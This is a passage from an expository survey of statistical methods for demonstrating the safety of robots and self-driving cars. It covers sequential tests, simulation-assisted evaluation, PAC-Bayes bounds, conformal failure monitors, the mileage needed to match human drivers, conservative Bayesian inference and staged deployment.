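The 2023 paper also turns each bound into a safety test, which a robot passes if its upper bound is no higher than the limit. An unsafe robot passes with probability at most δ, the error rate that the tester chose. The share of approved robots that are unsafe can still be higher than δ. Suppose the limit is 1 collision per 1,000 trips, a hundred robots have rates just above it, and ten others have rates a third as high. After 3,000 trips each, about five of the hundred and four of the ten would pass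 a test with δ = 5%, so more than half the approved robots would exceed the limit.

A developer who picks the best of several policies, or who tests successive software versions, has more chances to pass by luck. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager show that the bound must be corrected for this. A simple correction divides the permitted probability of error equally among the candidates. With ten candidates, it raises the upper bound on the failure rate after 50 trials without a failure from 5.8% to 10.1%.

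### Stopping a test early

A tester who adds trials after seeing a failure can no longer claim the original confidence level. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 10% of the time, a tester can require no failures in 29 trials, at most one in 46, or at most two in 61. Each test is valid if the tester picks it in advance. But if the tester starts with 29 trials and extends to 46 and then 61 whenever the robot falls short, a robot that fails exactly 10% of the time will pass with probability 9%. With no limit on extensions, that robot is certain to pass eventually.

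Sequential tests allow for this. Imagine that the tester starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the robot fails at least 10% of the time. Each success multiplies the money by 1.08 and each failure by 0.28. If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, the expected multiple is

0.9 × 1.08 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 1,

and at higher failure rates it is lower. By the gambling argument behind barrier certificates, the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 5%. The tester can check the result after every trial and reject the claim once the money reaches £20. This flexibility has a price. The robot needs 39 successes in a row instead of 29, and each failure adds about 17 more.

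Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP spreads the permitted error over them. In the towel experiment, an early version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have identified the later version as better after 19 to 23 trials of each. In another experiment, a policy for cleaning up a spill succeeded 80% of the time with a familiar towel and mug but only 28% with unfamiliar ones. STEP would have detected this difference within 13 trials in each condition.

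Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. None of the sequential tests could distinguish two policies that put the carrot on the plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials per policy with a conventional test. Many robotics papers use large-sample approximations to avoid needing so many trials, but *AnyRank* (2026) warns that the approximations are often unreliable with the few trials that are practical on hardware.

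*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) presents a method that gives partial credit for progress on a task. On data that include more than 4,500 trials of physical robots, the method needed up to 50% fewer trials than sequential tests based only on success or failure. Partial credit makes sense for choosing between two towel-folding policies, but it measures usefulness rather than safety. A robot that never moves would get no credit, though it would be much safer than one that hit someone after nearly finishing the task.

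### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Some of the required information can come from simulation if real trials correct its errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some tasks both in simulation and on the real robot. In its simplest form, their method, SureSim, estimates

real success rate ≈ simulated success rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials.

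Suppose an arm succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated tasks, and in 60 paired trials the real arm does 8 percentage points worse than the simulated one. The estimated success rate of the real arm is then 82%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid even with small samples and inaccurate simulators, provided that the environments are drawn at random from those of interest.

Badithela and colleagues tested it on an arm that picks up toy kitchen items, with partial credit for incomplete attempts. With 60 real objects, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 18.7 percentage points wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 16 points, which would have taken over 25% more work on the real arm without simulation. The benefit depended on how well each simulated result predicted its real counterpart. For a vision-language-action model called π0, the reduction in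 real-arm work was about 20% when the correlation was 0.59 and zero when it was −0.05. Extra simulation cannot remove the uncertainty about the difference between real and simulated results, because the testers can estimate that difference only from the 60 pairs.

Chen and Weng use many simulators, each of which predicts how well the robot will do, and don't need matched pairs. The predictions determine how much to bet before each real trial, and simulators that predict well gain influence over later bets. Only real results change the amount of money, so the interval remains valid however bad the simulators are and whenever the tester stops. Their intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of the methods they compared them with, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

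These gains disappear for a robot that never fails. To rule out a failure rate q, the tester bets against it, and a safe trial can multiply the tester's money by at most 1/(1 − q), because a bet with a larger payoff would leave the tester in debt after a failure. After n safe trials the money is at most 1/(1 − q)^n, and it must reach 20 to rule out q at 95% confidence, which is the same condition as the zero-failure rule. Even with perfect simulators, 3,000 safe trips can't support a limit lower than about 1 in 1,000.

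*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a statistical model to choose the most informative real trials, up to a limit of 100. It varies the camera viewpoint, the height of the table and the position of the object. The result describes performance on a fixed set of combinations of these factors, so a hospital would still have to find out how often each combination occurs on its wards.

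### PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments

A Clopper-Pearson bound requires fresh trials after training, because a policy may do unusually well in the places where it learned. PAC-Bayes bounds allow developers to train and certify a robot in the same environments. The developer first fixes a probability distribution P over possible policies. Training then produces a new distribution Q, and the robot uses a policy drawn at random from Q. If such policies fail on average in a share r of N training environments, then with probability at least 1 − δ their average failure rate in new environments is at most

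r + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far training moved the distribution from P. It acts as a penalty for fitting the robot too closely to its training environments.

Suppose a household robot trains in 1,000 kitchens, fails in 2% of them, and has a divergence of 10. At 95% confidence, the PAC-Bayes bound on its failure rate in new kitchens is 11.3%. A tighter version of the formula helps when there are no failures, but reaching a bound of 1 in 1,000 with the same divergence would still take about 18,600 kitchens. A finished policy could reach that bound by completing one trial in each of 2,995 new kitchens without a failure. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when developers have too few environments to set some aside for testing.

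The training kitchens must also be random draws from the same population as the new ones, so a bound derived from kitchens in city flats does not cover those in farmhouses. Even within that population, the bound limits only the average failure rate across kitchens, so the robot could fail constantly in one family's kitchen if it did well in most others.

### Conformal prediction for failure warnings

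A monitor that warns of an approaching failure could give the robot time to stop. Conformal prediction can set the monitor's alarm threshold so that it misses few failures. Suppose testers have recorded 19 runs that ended in a collision, and the monitor gave each run a danger score beforehand. They set the alarm to sound whenever a score is at least as high as the lowest of these 19. If the next run heading for a collision comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The monitor misses the collision only if the new score is lower than all the others, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 20.

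That probability averages over the 19 recorded runs as well as the new one. An unlucky set of recordings can produce a much worse monitor, and the monitor's true miss rate has about a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. The average also covers all kinds of collision together, so the monitor could miss every fast collision while catching the slow ones. Collecting the recordings is hard if the robot is already fairly safe. A robot that collides once in 10,000 runs would need about 190,000 runs to produce 19 collisions.

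*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) avoids the need for recorded failures by looking for inconsistent actions and lack of progress on the task. This is more practical, but a threshold set using only successful runs can guarantee a low rate of false alarms but not of missed failures.

Warnings are valuable if the robot can recover. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that fifty independent steps, each 98% reliable, all succeed only 36% of the time. If a monitor caught 90% of the failures and the robot recovered from 90% of those, each step would succeed 99.6% of the time and the whole sequence 83%. But recovery doesn't help if the failure has already hurt someone.

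The methods in this table all provide guarantees, but they average over different things.

| Method | Guarantee | Random draws it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, 95% | The bound is at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of repeated tests | Trials of one fixed policy |
| Betting, 95% | The interval contains the true average at every stopping point in at least 95% of repeated tests | Whole sequences of real trials |
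| SureSim, 90% | The interval contains the average real score in at least 90% of repeated evaluations | Environments, and the choice of which to test on the real robot |
| PAC-Bayes, 95% | The average failure rate in new environments is below the bound for at least 95% of training sets | Training environments; the failure rate also averages over new environments and policies |
| Conformal warning, 95% | The monitor catches the next failure with probability at least 95% | Recorded failures and the new one together |

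### ROBOGATE, a deployment gate with five thresholds

A company deciding whether to release a robot may prefer a simple checklist. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, proposes one for factory robots that pick up and place objects. To pass, a policy must meet all five of these conditions:

- It grasps successfully at least 92% of the time.
- It takes at most 1.1 times as long as a baseline controller.
- It has no collisions.
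- It drops the object in at most 3% of episodes.
- Its rate of missed grasps is at most 1.2 times the baseline's.

The test consists of 68 simulated scenarios. ROBOGATE also calculates a "Confidence Score" from 0 to 100, but this is a weighted performance score, not a measure of statistical confidence.

Passing does not by itself support any claim about the probability of failure in a factory. Kim chose 20 ordinary scenarios, 15 edge cases, 10 adversarial ones and 23 with randomised conditions such as lighting, and a factory would probably have a different mixture. If the scenarios were random draws from a factory's work and the simulator were exact, 68 episodes without a collision would put the collision rate below 4.3% with 95% confidence. A robot that collided in 1% of episodes would have an even chance of completing all 68 without a collision. A policy could drop two objects and still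 meet the 3% limit, although the upper bound on its drop rate would be 9.0%.

The collision count includes any contact between the robot and an object other than its target. It is closer to a measure of harm than the success rate is, but it can't be converted into an injury rate because the simulations contain no people.

Kim tested seven vision-language-action models, and none succeeded in any scenario. One of them, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded 97.65% of the time on a benchmark in a different simulator. Kim attributes the gap to differences between the simulators and argues that a fault in the test set-up is unlikely because a scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. But a scripted controller does not have to interpret camera images, so a fault in how the models received images or sent commands could also explain the result.

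The same version of GR00T had no collisions, which would satisfy one of the five conditions. But it never picked anything up, so its record is weak evidence of how safely it would move an object past obstacles. It would fail Kim's gate because of its success rate, and this case is a good reason to require several thresholds at once.

Kim plans 500 trials on a real arm, some in conditions that the simulations classified as safe and others in conditions classified as dangerous. These trials could show whether the classifications are correct. To estimate the failure rate in a particular factory from the results, its owner would also need to know how often each condition occurs there.

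## What failure-free miles and hours can prove

Each hour a robot works without hurting anyone counts as a passed trial, and nobody has to reset the scene as they would in a laboratory. Such a record can establish fairly low failure rates. For the rarest failures, collecting enough hours would take impractically long unless engineers add evidence from before deployment.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the lowest rates

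In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot show that life-critical software is reliable enough, because it would take far too much testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year about requirements for what they called "ultra-high reliability".

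Demonstrating aviation's requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours. That is 342,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running day and night, and the software would have to stay the same throughout. A single failure would raise the hours needed to 4.7 billion.

A clean record also predicts less about the future than people might expect. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, then after n failure-free hours the chance of another m is

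(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

A machine that has run for a year without a failure therefore has only about an even chance of getting through the next year.

One of two possible shortcuts Butler and Finelli also examined is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as engineers fix faults, then extrapolate it. They found that these reliability growth models do not remove the need for excessive testing. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when control passed from the car to a human driver. They consider the forecasts useful for planning tests but warn against treating disengagements as a measure of safety. As a car improves, its safety driver may trust it too much and fail to take over when necessary. A company can also reduce disengagements by testing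 on easier roads, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate programs, each of which fails in 1 hour out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers could check each program's failure rate in about 300,000 hours, but to check independence they would have to measure how often both fail together, which takes as long as testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Their objection also applies to the independent sensing systems that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on.

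Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can support only "relatively modest" claims of reliability. The hospital's limit of 1 collision in 1,000 trips is modest in this sense. A limit on road deaths is harder to demonstrate because human drivers cause so few per mile.

### How many miles it takes to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Under the zero-failure rule, self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone, which showed with the same confidence that their death rate was below about 210 times the benchmark.

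| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A car that is only slightly better than human drivers would probably fail the 275-million-mile test. If its death rate were 20% lower, it would have a 9% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. To allow for deaths during the test, Kalra and Paddock use

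n = λ × (1.645/(H − λ))²,

where H is the human death rate per mile, λ is the car's and 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a 20% improvement, n is about 5 billion miles. Even then, a car that really is 20% better has only a 50% chance of proving that it is better at all. The 11 billion miles in the table raise that chance to 80%. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the 5-billion-mile figure relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This is correct but matters little here, because the test would involve about 43 deaths. An exact calculation lowers the chance of success at 5 billion miles from 50% to about 40%. The 275-million-mile figure does not use the approximation.

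The human benchmark is also uncertain. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car could pass the test and still be worse than human drivers by the time it went on sale. Reported crashes may be only half of all crashes. The death rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, so leaving them out would set a stricter standard and require more miles. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly but note that allowing for its uncertainty would also increase the required mileage.

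Larger fleets can drive the required miles sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. Waymo's cars in California now cover that distance in about two years. Kalra calls widespread deployment "the true test" and worries that overly strict standards might prevent it. But this test would expose the public to the risk it is meant to measure. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would kill three people on average over the 275 million miles.

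### Telling a dangerous car from a perfect one

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose a car has an accident with probability p in each hour of driving, and testers observe it for 1/p independent hours. The probability that they see no accident is

(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e⁻², or about 14%,

for any p below 0.1. When p is small, the actual probability is close to 37%. In that case the results are identical to those of a car that never has accidents, so no rule for interpreting them could tell the two cars apart. Testing for three times as long reduces the probability to 5%, which is the zero-failure rule again.

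They apply this to a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a thousand times below their estimate for human drivers. A billion hours at 30 miles an hour is 30 billion miles, and showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take about 90 billion miles without a death. Their human figure of 10⁻⁶ per hour is about three times Kalra and Paddock's rate at that speed, but correcting it would not make the test more practical.

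They add that changing a single line of the planning software would require driving all the miles again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new fault, which is the strictest possible view of an update. Even without an update, the miles may be weak evidence of safety, since a company could accumulate them on empty roads.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation doesn't include what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. A Bayesian prior can include that knowledge, but few assessors could defend a probability for every possible death rate. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the prior beliefs they can defend, then finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

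Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Let X be the unknown probability of a death per mile. The assessor makes two statements:

P(X ≤ ε) = a, and P(X ≥ l) = 1.

Here ε is the developers' engineering goal, a is the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets it, and l is a lower limit that no real car could beat. In the example, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times better than human drivers, and l is 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is.

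Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The claim to be tested is that X is below the human rate, θ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favourable prior puts all its weight on just two rates. For a record without deaths, it is easy to see which two:

- The share a must lie at or below ε. It does the claim least good at ε itself, because among the rates allowed there, ε makes a clean record least likely.
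- The remaining share, 1 − a, does the most damage just above θ. A car there fails the standard but is otherwise as likely as possible to produce a clean record.

After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the threshold is therefore at least

a(1 − ε)^n / [a(1 − ε)^n + (1 − a)(1 − θ)^n].

With these numbers, every 64 million clean miles double the odds that the car meets the threshold. An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. That takes slightly more than one doubling, or 69 million miles. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and needs more than seven doublings, or 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is what an assessor who starts out about 49% confident would need.

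The method works the same way for machines with looser targets. If the hospital starts out 90% confident that its robot hits someone on at most 1 trip in 10,000, it needs 830 clean trips, instead of 2,995, to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If it starts out 10% confident, it needs 5,710.

No number of failure-free miles can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has not specified how likely rates below that goal are. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the least favourable prior depends on the question. An assessor who wants the expected number of deaths needs a different prior, and reusing the one from this calculation would make the answer too optimistic.

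### What one death does to the claim

If the car kills someone just as it completes its 69 million miles, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to less than 1 in 500,000. The third column of the table gives the results of Zhao and colleagues' formula for a record with one death.

| Confidence before road testing | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
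| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 95% | none | 1.49 billion |

By comparison, the ordinary 95% confidence bound requires 435 million miles with one death. The conservative method requires so much more because the least favourable prior changes after a death. The new prior puts the good cars at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible, so a death is very strong evidence that a car is not one of them. If the assessor could justify a floor of 10⁻¹² instead, the required mileage for a starting confidence of 90% would fall from 1.56 billion to 920 million. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so after a death the required mileage depends heavily on the assessor's estimate of it.

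Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that finds no design fault, blames bad luck and asks permission to keep driving until the evidence again supports its original claim. If the car already had an extremely long clean record, the extra distance needed would approach 1/ε, or 9.2 billion miles, whatever the starting confidence. In another example, where the cars have caused 43 deaths and the threshold is 20% below the human rate, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

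### What could justify a 90% prior?

The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence. If that confidence were 95%, the car would need no road testing. A company that wants to deploy quickly therefore has a reason to argue for a high figure.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car when something goes wrong. These can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Assessors could then ask what fraction of similar systems, verified the same way, turned out to have no safety faults. Failure-free simulation would add some confidence.

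This is plausible for a fault such as a crashed computer, which a simple monitor can detect. It is much less plausible when the car has failed to recognise a pedestrian. Stopping is simple, but detecting the need to stop requires perception, which relies on machine learning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that changes to the learned software also change which failures the safety subsystem has to handle.

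There is also little historical evidence. An assessor who began with no opinion about how often such verification succeeds would need to see it succeed for eight out of eight earlier systems before putting the chance of another success at 90%. Showing that just one of those systems was a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27 billion miles of driving without a death.

The hundredfold goal contributes little to the saving. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is ten times as safe as human drivers needs 76 million clean miles instead of 69 million. If the goal is twice as safe, the figure is 137 million, still half of what Kalra and Paddock require. Companies would do better to defend a modest goal with good evidence than an extreme one with little. Even for a modest goal, 90% confidence is high for a car that has not yet driven on public roads.

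Someone must still turn the evidence into a number. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends the formal methods for questioning experts that American analysts used to assess nuclear risks. These methods let others inspect the experts' reasoning, but they don't identify a single correct probability. If experts could reasonably defend either 60% or 90%, the assessor should report the result for both. For a clean record, the results would be 235 million miles at 60% and 69 million at 90%.

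### When the miles are not independent

In Salako and Zhao's 2022 model, an assessor who doubts that miles are independent can lose confidence in a car as failure-free miles accumulate. In the most extreme case, the car fails on either every mile or none. Such a car can have an unacceptable average failure rate and still have a nearly 100% chance of a clean record of any length. A very good car with independent miles will eventually have a fatal accident, so a long enough clean record makes the extreme case the more likely explanation.

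How much this matters depends on the size of the doubt. For self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao use an engineering goal of 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile and a required limit of 10⁻⁸. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal and thinks there is a 1% chance that failures come in bursts, the guaranteed confidence is about 99% after a billion failure-free miles, 82% after 30 billion and below 1% after 100 billion. The decline comes too late to affect most companies. But if the chance of bursts is 5%, the confidence never reaches 95%. Salako and Zhao therefore warn that testing can be futile if the assessor is not confident enough at the start.

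Even for software simple enough that it could have no faults, the confidence that a failure-free record guarantees can stop rising before it reaches certainty. In one reactor example, the assessor starts out 70% confident that the software has no faults. If there is a 10% chance that failures come in bursts, even an endless failure-free record would guarantee no more than 87.5% confidence.

In some of the cases Salako and Zhao analyse, a record with a few isolated failures supports more confidence than a failure-free record of the same length. If a car fails once and then drives normally for many miles, its failures don't always come one after another. Consecutive failures reduce confidence and require more testing than the same number spread out. These results assume that the car stays the same after a failure, but most companies would change the software after a fatal crash.

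### When the record contains failures

Engineers who find a fault during a test often fix it and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an earlier proof that keeping the failure in the record is more cautious than starting over. An assessor who keeps it assumes that the repair changed nothing and calculates how much more testing the software needs.

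Their example concerns software that acts only on demand, as an emergency stop does. The goal is 99% confidence that it will work on the next 46 demands. One assessor uses a complete prior in which all failure probabilities are equally likely. Another accepts only two statements from that prior: a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and a 1 in a million chance that it is below 1 in a million. The table gives the total number of demands each assessor needs.

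| Failures observed | Complete prior | Two statements only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The two assessors agree on everything the second is willing to state, but the second needs about ten times as many demands when there are no failures. The difference comes entirely from details of the complete prior that the second has no evidence for. The ratio falls to about five by the ninth failure, but the difference does not disappear as failures accumulate.

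A single failure can make a claim permanently impossible to support, no matter how many successes follow. This would have happened if the second assessor's main statement had concerned failure probabilities below 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. At a failure probability of 1 in 4,000, software handles 46 demands in a row only 98.9% of the time, and the assessor's statements don't rule out that probability. To recover from a failure, an assessor needs prior evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. An assessor who had allowed only for perfect or bad software would have to conclude after a failure that it was bad.

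### When the record omits the type of failure

A log may record that something failed without recording how. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a monitor that watches a self-driving car's planned movements and intervenes when one looks dangerous. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason (a false alarm) or by letting a dangerous movement through (a miss). The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. The distinction between false alarms and misses makes no difference while the record is clean, but it becomes important after the first failure.

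Suppose the first failure is a miss. The assessor's initial confidence was compatible with an excellent monitor that raises an occasional false alarm but never misses anything. If the log records the failure as a miss, the monitor cannot be of this kind. In the least favourable case, all of the assessor's confidence depended on the monitor being of this kind, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero and no later success can restore it. If the log records only "one failure", the failure could have been a false alarm, so the monitor could still be excellent and later successes can restore the guaranteed confidence. The assessor with less information ends up more confident, even though both used a method designed to be cautious.

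An assessor can avoid the permanent drop to zero by justifying a small minimum probability for each type of failure, such as the 10⁻¹⁵ that Salako and Muhammad use. A monitor that had made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure would then need roughly 10 trillion more to restore the original claim, about a thousand times as many as an assessor would calculate from the coarse log. At ten decisions a second per car, 10,000 cars would take about three years of continuous driving to make that many. But decisions a tenth of a second apart are hardly independent, so even more would be needed.

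If the types of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the guaranteed confidence for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two misses, two false alarms or one of each. The result is cautious, but it can leave the assessor with no guaranteed confidence, so it is usually better to record each failure's type when it happens.

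When the monitor brakes and no collision follows, it can be hard to tell whether the car narrowly avoided one or stopped for no reason. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so their answer depends on how accurate the simulation is. Salako and Muhammad assume that the resulting labels are correct. They also leave open how to convert failures per decision into injuries per mile, which is what the public would want to know.

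## Staged deployment as evidence accumulates

A company can hardly drive the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires without already running a large service. In a staged deployment, the company starts with a few cars and uses their record to decide how many more to add. It limits exposure so that a serious failure is unlikely before the next decision, but it doesn't prove a failure rate at the start. He et al. would instead prove before release that the failure rate is below a threshold θ, then lower θ later.

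### Certifying an aircraft for its first six months

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) used this idea in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software that nobody could test for long enough. The goal is that no aircraft of a given type ever has a catastrophic failure, and a successful type may make 100 million flights or more. Flight tests before certification might cover only 1,000 flights.

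Their argument starts with the careful development work that regulators require. This work justifies some probability P that the software has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, which causes a failure with probability q on each flight, the chance of n flights without a failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n.

The first term stays the same however many flights the aircraft make, while the second shrinks towards zero. The 1,000 test flights give little evidence of how much of the second term will be left after 100 million flights. But the regulator doesn't have to approve 100 million flights at the start. Ten new aircraft making four flights a day would make about 7,300 in six months, only about seven times the number of test flights. If none fails, the regulator will have evidence from 8,300 flights when deciding about the next six months and a larger fleet.

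Rushby and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and suggested ways to test it. One was to ask certifiers how many systems, out of 100 that had passed a given set of checks, might ever fail because of a flaw those checks should have caught.

### How much operation a clean record supports

Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that its robot has no fault that could make it hit someone, and the robot has completed n trips without contact. If there is a fault that causes contact with probability q per trip, the chance that the next m trips are also free of contact is

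[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^n].

The hospital doesn't know q, so it uses the value that makes this chance lowest. A fault that strikes often would probably have shown up already, and one that strikes extremely rarely will probably not show up in the next m trips either. The worst value lies in between. For m = n, writing x for (1 − q)^n turns the formula into

(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x),

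which is lowest when x = √90 − 9, or about 0.487. The chance is then 97.4%. After 1,000 clean trips, the worst fault is one that strikes on about 1 trip in 1,390.

| Further trips after 1,000 clean ones | Guaranteed chance of no contact |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.4% |
| 3,000 | 95.1% |
| 5,000 | 94.0% |
| 10,000 | 92.7% |
| Any number | 90% |

Only the ratio of future to past trips matters, so after 10,000 clean trips, the guarantee for another 10,000 would be 97.4%. If the hospital doubles the robot's total number of trips at each stage, the risk of contact is at most 2.6% per stage. The risks of many stages can't add up to more than 10%, because the hospital is 90% sure that the robot has no fault. The guarantee is weakest at the first stage, when the robot has made no trips. It is then 90% even for a single trip, because a fault could cause contact every time.

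Few engineers would give a machine controlled by a learned model a 90% chance of having no dangerous fault. Suppose the hospital instead claims only to be 90% confident that the robot hits someone on at most 1 trip in 100,000. After 1,000 clean trips, the guarantee for the next 1,000 is 96.4%, slightly lower than under the no-fault assumption. For the next 10,000 trips it is 83.9%, and it keeps falling as it covers more future trips. With this more believable claim, the hospital can still justify short stages but not an open-ended release.

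### Release policies for a growing fleet

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this reasoning into a method, called confidence bootstrapping, for deciding how fast a fleet may grow. The operator chooses a required probability of no mishaps. The "confidence horizon" is how much further operation the record without mishaps supports at that probability. If the operator requires 95% and starts out 92% confident that there is no dangerous fault, the horizon is five times the amount of operation so far.

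How long that lasts depends on the size of the fleet:

- With a constant fleet, two months without a mishap support another ten months.
- If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. The horizon h after time t then satisfies (t + h)² = 6t², so h is 1.45t. One year supports almost another year and a half.
- If the factory suddenly quadruples production after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. It doesn't recover until year eight.

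By the same reasoning, a fleet whose total mileage doubled every year would always have a horizon of about 2.6 years, however good its record.

Bishop and colleagues work through an example for vehicles that do simple jobs on closed sites, such as trucks in a mine. Five vehicles operate for two years without a mishap. If the fleet stayed at five, this record would support ten more years of operation. Adding ten vehicles a month cuts that period to about ten months. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never drops below 15.4 months, which gives managers more time to notice a problem.

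Their example for public roads is more cautious. The assessor is 80% confident that a car's accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, roughly the fatal accident rate of human drivers, and requires a 90% chance of no mishap. The horizon is then three times the amount of past operation. One test car drives for the first month, three cars for the second and nine for the third. The company now has 13 vehicle-months of operation without a mishap, which support another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars.

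Like the zero-failure rule, the method assumes independent trips and unchanged conditions. It counts only mishaps caused by the self-driving system, and a single one destroys all confidence, at least in the version that relies on the absence of faults. This is reasonable early on, because a car with an accident rate of 10⁻⁸ per kilometre has only a 0.1% chance of an accident in its first 100,000 kilometres. It becomes unworkable for a large fleet, where even very safe cars will eventually have accidents. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for the whole life of vehicles on closed sites, but only for the early operation of cars on public roads.

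### Does bootstrapping put the public at undue risk?

In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Koopman objects that bootstrapping from test miles exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer also argues that the system is probably perfect. He sees the same problem with phased releases of software updates. In his slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this.

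The public-road example supports him. If each of the nine cars drives 10,000 kilometres a month, they will cover 390,000 kilometres by the end of the horizon. At the human rate that Bishop and colleagues use, the chance of a fatal accident over that distance is about 0.4%. The policy allows up to 10%, or 26 times as much. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, but pedestrians have not agreed to it. The first month is worse, because the guarantee before any driving is at most 80%. A safety driver would reduce the risk, but then a clean month would partly reflect the driver's skill.

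Koopman would rather justify expanding deployment by the safety case than by the miles driven. He and Michael Wagner describe a similar approach in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Before release, the developer does as much testing and simulation as is feasible, follows established engineering standards and maintains a strong safety culture. After release, it checks the claims in the safety case against what happens on the road and investigates near misses without waiting for injuries. For example, the hospital's safety case might claim that the robot always detects people before it comes within two metres of them. If it repeatedly failed to do so, the hospital would stop expanding the service even though nobody had been hurt.

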